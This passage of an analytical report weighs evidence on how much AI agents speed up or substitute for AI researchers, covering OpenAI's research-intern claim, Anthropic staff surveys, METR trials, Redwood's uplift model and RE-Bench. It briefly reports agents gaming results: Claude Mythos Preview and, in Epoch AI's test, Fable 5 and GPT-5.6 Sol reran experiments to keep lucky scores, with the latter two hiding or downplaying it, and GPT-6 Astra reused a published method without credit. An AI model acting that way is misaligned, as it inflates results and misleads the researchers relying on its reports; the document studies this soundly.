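Anthropic accepts that this isn't a like-for-like comparison with people, and mainly uses the test to compare its models with one another, which it suits better because every model faces the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 more wins, and with only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Claude has probably improved at this kind of decision, but how much is quite uncertain.

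### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, but limited the claim to supervised work on clearly specified problems, some of which would take a person several days. Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition and graded its own work, and that most of its evidence concerned spending and volume.

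The objection is fair, and the evidence is thinnest for tasks lasting several days. The intervention figure covers tasks of four to eight hours, at most one working day, and OpenAI's text gives no success or intervention rate for longer tasks. Agents would probably need more help with those. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work without an intervention, and the days are independent, it has a 12.5% chance of getting through three days without one.

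The claim can hold even if the agent needs help, because the definition includes human direction and human interns need plenty of it. But OpenAI counts interventions without measuring how much work each one takes. One might be a few-second reminder to use a different dataset, and another might be an afternoon spent redesigning the experiment. A researcher who has to spend two days supervising a three-day task gains very little.

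The debugging test supports the claim better than the session data do. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the bugs, some of which had taken experienced researchers days. But debugging is only one kind of research task. The card that reported the score, published three days before the announcement, also placed it below the company's indicative threshold for High. That score doesn't contradict the claim, because the standard for High is a mid-career research engineer, not an intern.

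In November, OpenAI went further and rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). This is also the company's own assessment, but a model that really was as useful as a mid-career engineer would almost certainly meet the looser definition of an intern.

OpenAI's claim is therefore probably true as worded, partly because an agent could satisfy it by completing just some multi-day tasks with an unspecified amount of help. To find out whether agents are as good as human interns, OpenAI could give both the same multi-day tasks and the same amount of a supervisor's time, then have researchers grade the results without knowing who had produced them.

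## Staff surveys of how much faster AI makes them

Agents that fall short of a human intern can still save a researcher many hours a week. But if she has to check everything an agent does, it may save her very little, even if it matches an intern. Anthropic has repeatedly surveyed its staff to estimate how much they gain from AI. Their average answer rose from 1.5 times as much work in August 2025 to about four times as much in March 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic changed the question, the answer options and probably the way of averaging in between.

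### The August 2025 survey

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and getting 50% more done because of it. They reported that a year earlier, they had used Claude in 28% of their work and got 20% more done.

Anthropic got the year-earlier figures by asking staff to recall them in the same survey that asked about the present. Respondents who know how much the tools have improved can easily infer that they must have gained much less from them a year ago, and answer accordingly. In the form that staff filled in, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questions about the past also have a wider scope. They cover "Claude/other AI tools", while those about the present cover only Claude. Anyone who had joined within the year was presumably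 describing a different job when answering about the past.

Staff chose from ranges, such as 20–40% more work done in the same time, and the highest range was "more than 100%". To average the answers, Anthropic had to pick a number for each range, but the highest range has no upper limit. About 14% of respondents chose it. If Anthropic counted each of them as gaining 110% when they had gained 300%, the correct average would be about 77% instead of 50%. Unlike most of the other flaws, this one could make the published figure too low.

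Just over half of the respondents (68) answered posts in the company's Slack. Anthropic also directly messaged 207 people on 20 teams it had picked, and 64 replied. Anthropic warns that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond, and that staff may have exaggerated the benefits because the survey wasn't anonymous; the form starts with a field for the respondent's name. Respondents also work for the company that sells Claude, and many presumably own shares in it, so they have reasons to believe Claude is useful even in an anonymous survey.

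Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. This included interactive dashboards, documentation and experiments that weren't worth running by hand. If an employee used to produce 100 units of work and now produces 150, Claude is involved in about 88 of the 150 (59%), and she would otherwise have skipped about 24 of those 88 (27%). She now produces 126 units of the work she would have done anyway, a gain of 26% instead of 50%. The 26% is only a rough illustration, because the calculation combines averages from separate questions and the survey doesn't specify whether a percentage of "work" means hours or results.

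For nearly every type of task, staff reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some people saved a lot of time, while others spent much longer, often because they had to fix Claude's code or work out how it functioned. The form gave lines of code, documents and plots as examples of output, so an employee could truthfully report a large increase without having produced anything more useful. Anthropic points out that merged pull requests per engineer rose 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code, which roughly fits a 50% gain, but work that nobody needed, such as an unused dashboard, would raise both figures.

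### Smaller polls in the system cards

Anthropic has also polled small groups of staff when assessing new models. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes one such poll, which had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a poll of 16 people on how much Claude had increased their productivity. A comment on the forum post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the results. Estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling) and a mean of 152%. With so few people, one high answer can raise the mean a lot. If only one person answered 700%, the mean for the other 15 was about 115%.

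That same month, according to another comment on the post, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed on a podcast that coding models gave a "15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. Amodei was probably talking about the company's overall progress, and the 16 respondents about their own work, so the numbers, though far apart, don't necessarily conflict.

Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule out a dangerous ability to do AI research, so the tests could no longer rule it out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had instead relied primarily on the 16 employees' survey answers. The company used these answers to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and therefore that the risk from automated research was very low.

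Those answers also went down after Anthropic discussed the question with the employees, as it mentions in its next assessment. Such a conversation can clear up a misunderstanding about what replacing a junior researcher involves, but it can also put pressure on an employee whose first answer would make the model harder to release. Anthropic could reduce that risk by having an outsider hold the conversations and question people who gave low answers as closely as those who gave high ones.

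### The fourfold estimate of March 2026

Anthropic's best-known figure comes from an informal Slack poll about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that staff were already using before its announcement in April. The Mythos Preview system card gave the result but not the question, which the company published later that month in the Opus 4.7 system card. The Opus 4.7 card also circulates in an unofficial Chinese translation, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026).

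Anthropic asked staff how much AI had increased their output over the past week, compared with having no access to any model. They could choose 1 (no gain), 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, or 20 times and above. Anthropic told them to think of core team projects they would have worked on with or without AI, to give a quick estimate, and to skip the question if they hadn't made meaningful use of Mythos Preview. About 130 volunteers took part.

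The average answer was about four times, but Anthropic has described that average in two ways. Both system cards give it as a geometric mean, found by multiplying all n answers together and taking the nth root, which reduces the influence of very high answers. If three employees answer 2, 3 and 10, the ordinary mean is 5, the geometric mean is 3.9 and the median is 3. Anthropic's essay on AI building itself instead attributes the estimate of around four times to the median respondent.

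The median could be 4, which wasn't one of the options, only if exactly half of the respondents chose 3 or less and the other half chose 5 or more. More likely, the essay used "median" loosely for the geometric mean, or Anthropic estimated a midpoint between the options. In that case the middle respondent chose either 3 or 5, and it would be useful to know which.

| Survey | Respondents | Average reported output, compared with no AI | Highest option or answer |
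|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 132 | 1.5 times (mean) | "More than 100%" |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) | 8 times |
| March 2026, Mythos Preview | About 130 | About 4 times (geometric mean) | 20 times and above |

The August survey probably couldn't have produced a fourfold average, because its top option was "more than 100%". An employee who thought Claude had made her five times as productive would have ticked the same box as a colleague who thought he had slightly more than doubled his output. The March options went up to 20 times but, unlike those in August, didn't include being slowed down by AI. People who are unsure of their answer may also take the list of options as a hint about what is normal.

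One commenter on the forum post divided 4 by 2.52 and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity than Opus 4.6. That compares a geometric mean for 130 people with an ordinary mean for 16 others. Anthropic designed the March poll to get estimates for both models from the same people, which would allow a better comparison, but the card gives an average only for Mythos Preview.

The instruction to skip the question sensibly excluded people who hadn't used Mythos Preview and so couldn't judge it, but it also excluded anyone who had tried the model briefly and gone back to working without it. The average therefore applies to people who had found a use for the model and chose to answer the poll.

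The model's novelty may also have raised their answers. Another commenter has noticed that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it sped up most and forget the ones it didn't speed up. Suppose an engineer spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 16 on meetings, reading and planning. If AI makes her coding ten times faster, the same work takes 18.4 hours, an overall speedup of about 2.2 times. But if she is thinking mainly about the coding, she could easily answer 5 or 10.

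Anthropic has become more cautious in how it describes the figure. In the Mythos Preview card, it took the fourfold average seriously and found it consistent with its experience. In the Opus 4.7 card, it was highly uncertain about the number and didn't expect quick answers to be reliable. It noted that many employees had moved on to different kinds of work since the models were weaker, which makes the week without AI harder to imagine. It still thought the question might be useful for tracking changes over time.

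Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) covered Anthropic's essay on 4 June. By then, the company expected that the true uplift in March had been "somewhat lower" than reported, because respondents may not have thought the question through carefully and because METR had shown that developers can overestimate their own speedup. It still considered the overall claim plausible and concluded that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster. "Somewhat lower" could mean 3.5 times or 2 times, which is an important difference.

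### Whether Claude could replace a junior researcher

Anthropic asked 18 employees a different set of questions about Mythos Preview. The form, which Anthropic also published with Opus 4.7, compared the model with employees at L4, the company's entry level for technical staff. For each of eleven abilities, respondents said whether the model already had it, would probably have it after three months of work on its scaffolding (the prompts, tools and other software around a model), or probably wouldn't.

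About 13 of the 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could already manage a day-long task by itself, even one as ambiguous as they would give an L4. About 12 thought it could carry out a clearly scoped week-long task with some guidance. Only about two thought it understood team and company priorities as well as an L4 does.

One respondent thought the model could already replace an L4, and four gave it at least an even chance of doing so within three months. The survey counted the model as a replacement only if Anthropic would have no reason to hire more L4s, except perhaps to watch for sabotage. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, called this an extremely high bar and noted that respondents were almost evenly divided on whether the model could soon manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week.

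A poll of 18 people is too small to settle the matter. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, one "yes" would be compatible with anything from under 1% to about 27% of its staff holding that view. Counting votes is also an odd way to find out what a model can do, because the one person who said yes may have misread the question, or may have built a better setup than the other 17 and seen the model do things they hadn't. Anthropic suspects that the numbers would have fallen again after a discussion, but it didn't hold one this time. It also asked for only about ten minutes of each person's time, and the respondents had no training in forecasting.

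Employees can think Mythos Preview makes them several times as productive without thinking it could do a junior colleague's job. Anthropic gives an example of why. After finishing a task to speed up some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as a new best result. A researcher who spots this quickly loses little time, but couldn't leave the model to run a week's experiments alone. Staff also listed taste, checking its own work and following instructions among its weaknesses.

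Anthropic relied less on the polls in its decision on Mythos Preview than in the one on Opus 4.6. It placed Mythos Preview below its threshold for automated research mainly because the model didn't seem close to substituting for research staff, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking with employees and observing their work. Anthropic presented the poll of 18 as consistent with that judgement. It also argued that the estimated fourfold uplift would less than double the overall pace of progress.

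Respondents may have had an incentive to report large productivity gains, which make both the product and the person using it look good. They may also have been reluctant to say the model could replace an L4, because that would suggest the company can do without people like their junior colleagues and could bring stricter safety rules into force. If both incentives had an effect, Anthropic's figure for uplift would be too high and its count of people who thought the model could replace an L4 would be too low.

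Anthropic didn't poll staff separately about Opus 4.7, because it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, then the company's strongest generally available model.

### Speed, output and value

Much of the disagreement over the fourfold figure comes from different meanings of "more productive." The phrase can refer to speed (how much less time the same tasks take), output (how much more a person produces), or value (how much more the results are worth to the team). AI can change these by very different amounts.

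Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and, without AI, finishes ten tasks that take four hours each. With AI, each task takes two hours, so she finishes all ten in 20 hours. She spends the other 20 hours on 20 extra tasks, such as making charts and tidying old files, which take an hour each. Each extra task is worth a quarter as much as one of the original ten, which is why she didn't do them before. Without AI, each would have taken her six hours.

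| Meaning of uplift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on her old tasks | 4 hours ÷ 2 hours | 2 times |
| Number of tasks finished | 30 ÷ 10 | 3 times |
| Time that all 30 tasks would take by hand, compared with the time they took | 160 hours ÷ 40 hours | 4 times |
| Value of her work | (10 + 20 × ¼) ÷ 10 | 1.5 times |

All four answers are accurate, but only the last measures how much more her team gained from her week. She could truthfully report a fourfold gain to a colleague even though she produced only 50% more value.

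It isn't clear what she should have answered in Anthropic's March poll. The poll told respondents to consider only projects they would have done anyway, which is an improvement on most surveys and excludes her 20 extra tasks. She does the other ten twice as fast, so she might choose 2. But the poll also asked how much more she had produced, and on those ten tasks she produced the same amount as before, so she might choose 1. If she missed the instruction, she might choose 3 or 5. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may be thinking about how long everything they now do would take by hand, which gives the fourfold answer in this example.

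AI can also increase the value of people's work more than their speed. If it lets the engineer finish an important project that she couldn't have done before, her work may become far more valuable even though her old tasks take just as long. In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers described working well outside their specialities. One said he had built a complicated user interface that he couldn't otherwise have finished on time. An estimate of hours saved doesn't capture that benefit well.

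### METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR tried to separate these meanings in a survey of 349 technical workers, which it published in May. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. METR asked one question about speed and three about value:

- How long would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
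- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have delivered without AI?

The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question, 1.4 to 2 times for value. This fits METR's expectation that people use AI for a lot of work that would take them a long time by hand but isn't worth much. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the overall speedup is 3.9 times (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30).

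If Anthropic's staff exaggerate in the same proportion, a fourfold speedup would correspond to 1.9 to 2.7 times the value. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, which the public didn't, and they do different work from METR's respondents.

METR also doubts its own figures. The first and third questions should give matching answers, because someone who would need two months to deliver a month's worth of value would have delivered half of it in one, but the answers didn't match closely. METR also looked in detail at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and couldn't judge another two. The seventh person's agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that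 this had increased the quantity more than the value.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected their answers because they know about METR's earlier trial, in which developers misjudged their own speedup. They may also have corrected too much, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that most people would report smaller gains if they knew how others had misjudged theirs.

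The sample was far from random. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its employees' contacts, and paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

Respondents also estimated their gain in value for other years. The medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure has the same weakness as the year-earlier figures in Anthropic's August survey, because people were recalling it a year later. But it roughly matches what developers believed in METR's early 2025 trial, so people may remember their impressions fairly well, even if those impressions were wrong.

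### What a true fourfold gain would mean

Redwood Research objected to the fourfold figure soon after the Mythos Preview card came out, before the poll's wording was public. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from a strict definition of uplift. Anthropic's uplift is 4 if the company would consider it an even trade for all its technical employees to lose their AI but work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

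Redwood then estimates what such an uplift would do to the pace of AI progress. It attributes about a third of progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The other two thirds come from better methods, which depend on both staff and computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same and staff work L times as fast:

pace of progress = ⅓ + ⅔ × L^0.55

The exponent, 0.55, represents how much research depends on people as opposed to computing power. With L at 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's safety threshold is a doubling, which the formula reaches at an L of about 5.3. Redwood thinks exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 are also somewhat plausible, and they give very different results:

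| Exponent | Pace of progress if uplift is 4 times | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

With the highest exponent, a true fourfold uplift would already put Anthropic over its own threshold. In the Mythos Preview card, however, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood's formula would give that result only with an exponent of about 0.25, which is lower than any in the table.

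One possible explanation, according to Redwood Research, is that Anthropic doesn't think an answer of 4 in its poll represents a real fourfold uplift. If the poll mostly measures enthusiasm, progress might double only when the average answer reaches 40. Redwood would accept that explanation, but wants Anthropic to state it clearly and either publish the model behind its estimate or let outsiders review it.

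Redwood guessed that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic an uplift of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Under the formula, an uplift of 1.55 makes progress about 18% faster, which is within the range Amodei had suggested two months earlier for weaker models. If Redwood came to believe the uplift was really 4 times, its median forecast for AI that can take over coding would drop from about four years away to 1.3 years.

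The 1.55 is hardly better supported than the 4. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* bases it on conversations with Anthropic employees, which readers can't check, and on personal use of the model, as its author explains in the comments. Redwood calls the guess low-confidence. The guess also uses a much stricter definition than Anthropic's question, so both numbers could be roughly right. In the example of the engineer and her 30 tasks, she would answer fourfold for a week with a 1.5-fold gain in value.

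That makes a true fourfold uplift in Redwood's sense unlikely, and Anthropic's own doubts are further evidence against it. A real gain in value of 1.5 to 2.5 times would fit the surveys better, though nobody has measured it. That would still be a large gain, and it is probably larger now because staff have had several stronger models since March.

Redwood Research and METR broadly agree on how to improve the surveys, but they would ask different people. Redwood is most interested in employees who follow AI forecasting and understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if they aren't typical. It would also like a third party to ask staff at several companies the same questions. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' gains, because they already have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money.

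METR would also like to give people a reason to answer carefully. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but answers varied enormously and nobody had to pay. In a future version, METR would ask how much money people would accept to go without the tools for a month, then actually take the tools away from some participants for that long.

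## Outside studies that compare people and agents directly

METR's plan to take AI tools away from some people for a month extends its earlier experiment on single tasks. In this kind of trial, researchers randomly decide whether a developer may use AI on each task, then compare how long the tasks take with and without it. They can therefore measure how long work takes without AI, which survey respondents have to imagine.

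Other researchers run head-to-head tests, in which people and agents work separately on the same problem, ideally with the same time limit and scoring. Unlike the trials, which measure uplift, these tests measure what an agent can do on its own.

### METR's 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues tested whether AI made 16 experienced developers faster (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

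Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. The developers then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, the researchers flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. If so, the developer could use any tool or none, and most often used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, developers couldn't use any generative AI, including autocomplete. They reported how long each task took, including corrections after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens so the researchers could check for cheating.

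Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by writing longer code or splitting one change into several, as they could in a study that counts lines or pull requests. Becker and colleagues measured the change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is fairly good evidence of a slowdown but leaves its size very uncertain.

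The raw averages differed by even more, 34%. But the tasks assigned to AI by coin flip happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, so the researchers adjusted for this. The adjustment seems reasonable, because the developers made those forecasts before the coin flip and were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest.

They were much worse at predicting what AI would do for them, and so were the experts whom METR asked to guess the result:

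| Who estimated | Estimated change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Even after the study, the developers still believed that AI had sped them up. Developers rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they have little chance to notice that it is slowing them down. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for working faster.

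The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.80) but were actually working 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their fourfold gain by the same factor, the true figure would be about 2.7, which is still a large gain. The factor may differ for other people using a much stronger model.

### Why the developers slowed down

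The screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output, and doing nothing visible on the screen. Checking and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

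Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much from AI, knew their own code extremely well, and worked on large, complicated projects. The AI was often unreliable and lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. For example, a developer who has maintained a date parser for five years may know at once which line makes it fail on leap years, and could fix it in less time than she would need to explain the problem to an agent.

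Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This evidence is weak because splitting 16 people into groups leaves very few in each, and the researchers warn against relying on any single comparison of this kind.

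The trial also shows that lines of code can be a misleading measure of productivity. Developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. If those tasks took 19% longer, the developers wrote roughly 24% more code per hour worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19). A company that tracked only lines of code would have recorded a productivity gain even though the work took longer.

Earlier trials had found large speedups, but on simpler work. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to build a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool, took 56% less time. Everyone did the same task, which makes the two groups easy to compare. But a basic web server is the sort of program that appears many times in a model's training data, and the programmers did not have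 to fit theirs into a million lines of code that other people depended on.

Both results can be right. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large gains on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to speed up even the developers they studied. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. The same developer admitted keeping some important or daunting tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI. Developers holding back tasks became a far more serious problem in METR's next trial.

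### The follow-up and the developers who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the original study took part, along with 47 new ones, and they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
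| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for returning developers went from 19% more time with AI to 18% less. But both of the newer intervals include zero, so the data don't rule out that AI made no difference or even slowed people down a little. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, mostly because of what developers said in conversation. It considers the trial only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

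Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

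Holding back tasks like that makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would cut the time by 10% on seven and by 80% on the other three. If she submits only the seven, the measured saving is 10%. On all ten, AI would reduce her total from 20 hours to 13.8, a saving of 31%. Developers who refuse to join at all may have the most tasks like those three.

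Unfinished work could bias the result in the same direction. Developers were less likely to complete tasks that they had to do without AI, and one developer completed none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the tasks they finished would make working without AI look faster than it is.

The argument that these biases hide a large speedup assumes that developers know which tasks AI would help with most, but the first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps. A developer might refuse to work without AI because typing code by hand has become tedious, even if it takes no longer. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made some people less willing to put up with the inconvenience. Still, developers are unlikely to be wrong about a task they expected to take ten times as long by hand, and METR is probably right that its estimates are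 closer to a lower limit.

The size of the bias is harder to establish. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis from 2026, starts from an overall speedup of about 6% in METR's data. Adjusting for differences between tasks and developers, with assumptions that deliberately favour high speedups, raises this to about 20%. The analyst presents the higher figure as a way to explore the bias, not as a best guess. It is still far below fourfold, and most of the gap would have to come from stronger models, different work, or exaggeration by Anthropic's staff.

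### When one person runs several agents

Agents also made it difficult to time a task. Some developers in the follow-up worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and weren't sure how many hours to report. Suppose an engineer has five tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. She gives them to five agents at once, moves between them answering questions, and finishes all five in three hours. If she reports three hours for each task, AI appears to have made her 50% slower, even though she did ten hours' work in three.

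A researcher at an AI company may have agents running all day. A trial that times one task at a time could miss most of the benefit, unless the people running it also record how much of a person's attention each task takes.

METR is considering several new designs, each of which fixes some problems but worsens others. It could assign whole people, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and METR would need a larger group to detect an effect. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but this would lose the realism that made the first trial valuable. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. METR also plans to use records of how people work, along with more carefully worded questionnaires, because it considers surveys flawed but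 useful alongside other evidence.

An AI company could avoid much of the refusal problem by comparing two models rather than AI with no AI. It might give a random half of its teams a new model two weeks before the others and compare what each group finished. Staff would have little reason to refuse, because everyone would keep a capable agent. The result would show how much the new model added, but not how much staff gained from AI altogether.

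METR's trials don't provide a good estimate of uplift at OpenAI or Anthropic. Like senior engineers there, the first trial's participants were experts working on code they knew well. But research staff also write many new scripts that only a few people will use, and agents probably help more with those. Staff also have far more computing power than METR's developers had, and can sometimes use a model that isn't yet available to the public. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed applies better to these companies than the 19% slowdown does, because it depends less on which model the developers used.

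### RE-Bench and the effect of time limits

METR also built RE-Bench, one of the clearest head-to-head tests of people and agents on AI research work. Wijk, Lin and colleagues published it in November 2024. It has seven open-ended problems in research engineering. In one, the solver has to speed up a program that trains a model. In another, the solver runs small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. METR had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts and gave the same problems to agents running models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

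METR scored each attempt on a scale where 0 is the working but mediocre solution supplied with the problem and 1 is a strong reference solution. Of the human attempts, 82% scored above 0 and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. These human scores give the test an advantage over OpenAI's pull-request test, where nobody reported how a second engineer would have done.

Who won depended on how much time each side had:

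| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, spread over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they had usually tried many ideas before an expert had finished reading the code. A score four times as high is less impressive than it sounds, because an expert who is still setting up after two hours may have a score near zero. With more time, the experts built on what they had learned. Agents often did better by restarting many times and keeping the best result, but this helps less as the easy ideas run out.

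The researchers produced the 32-hour scores by combining separate attempts and taking the best result, so they compared the best of several experts with the best of many agent runs. Nobody worked on a problem for 32 hours in a row. A single expert with four working days might do better, because she could build on her first day's work instead of starting again, or worse, if her first idea was poor.

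A claim that an agent beats a researcher needs to state the time limit, because the ranking reversed between two hours and 32. At two hours, agents appeared to be far better than experts at research engineering. Experts were ahead at 32 hours, but that result alone doesn't show how useful agents could be for quick experiments.

RE-Bench's results are badly out of date as a guide to current models. One of its seven problems closely resembles Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, where Claude Mythos Preview far exceeded what Anthropic expects of a skilled researcher in a working day. An expert probably can no longer overtake an agent within a working day on problems like that, where the agent can check its own score. It is less clear how long an expert would now need to overtake an agent on problems that take weeks.

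Newer tests give agents much more time but often don't test people. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, agents work for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the best model scored 56%. Without a human result, it is unclear whether a team of engineers would have scored higher in the same time.

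### Trying to match a published discovery

Most RE-Bench problems involve improving a result on a preset measure. Epoch AI's InnovationEval is closer to a whole research project. An agent has to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The human baseline is a published paper that the agent hasn't seen.

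*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The comparison used a paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared how much each agent and the original paper had improved on the same strong baseline.

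Neither agent came close to matching the paper's improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that came from breaking the spirit of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods the agent already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

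Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised this would inflate the score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them. Anthropic had caught Mythos Preview doing much the same thing, so the behaviour doesn't appear to be specific to Epoch AI's test.

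Some newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original score. The agents therefore had difficulty making a known idea work, not just coming up with a good one.

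That evidence is stronger than the 15% figure, which comes from a single problem and compares two agents with a successful human project rather than an average one. Researchers publish the ideas that worked. If Epoch AI had given a good human researcher 3,000 GPU-hours and asked for something as effective as SDPO, she might well have failed too.

Agents far outdid the human researchers in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, but Anthropic had picked the problem because it suited automation. Epoch AI's agents worked on a better-explored question, where they had to beat a strong baseline and a finished piece of research. Agents can apparently do much better than people on one research problem and much worse on another, so a company that reports one such result should explain how it picked the problem.

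### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

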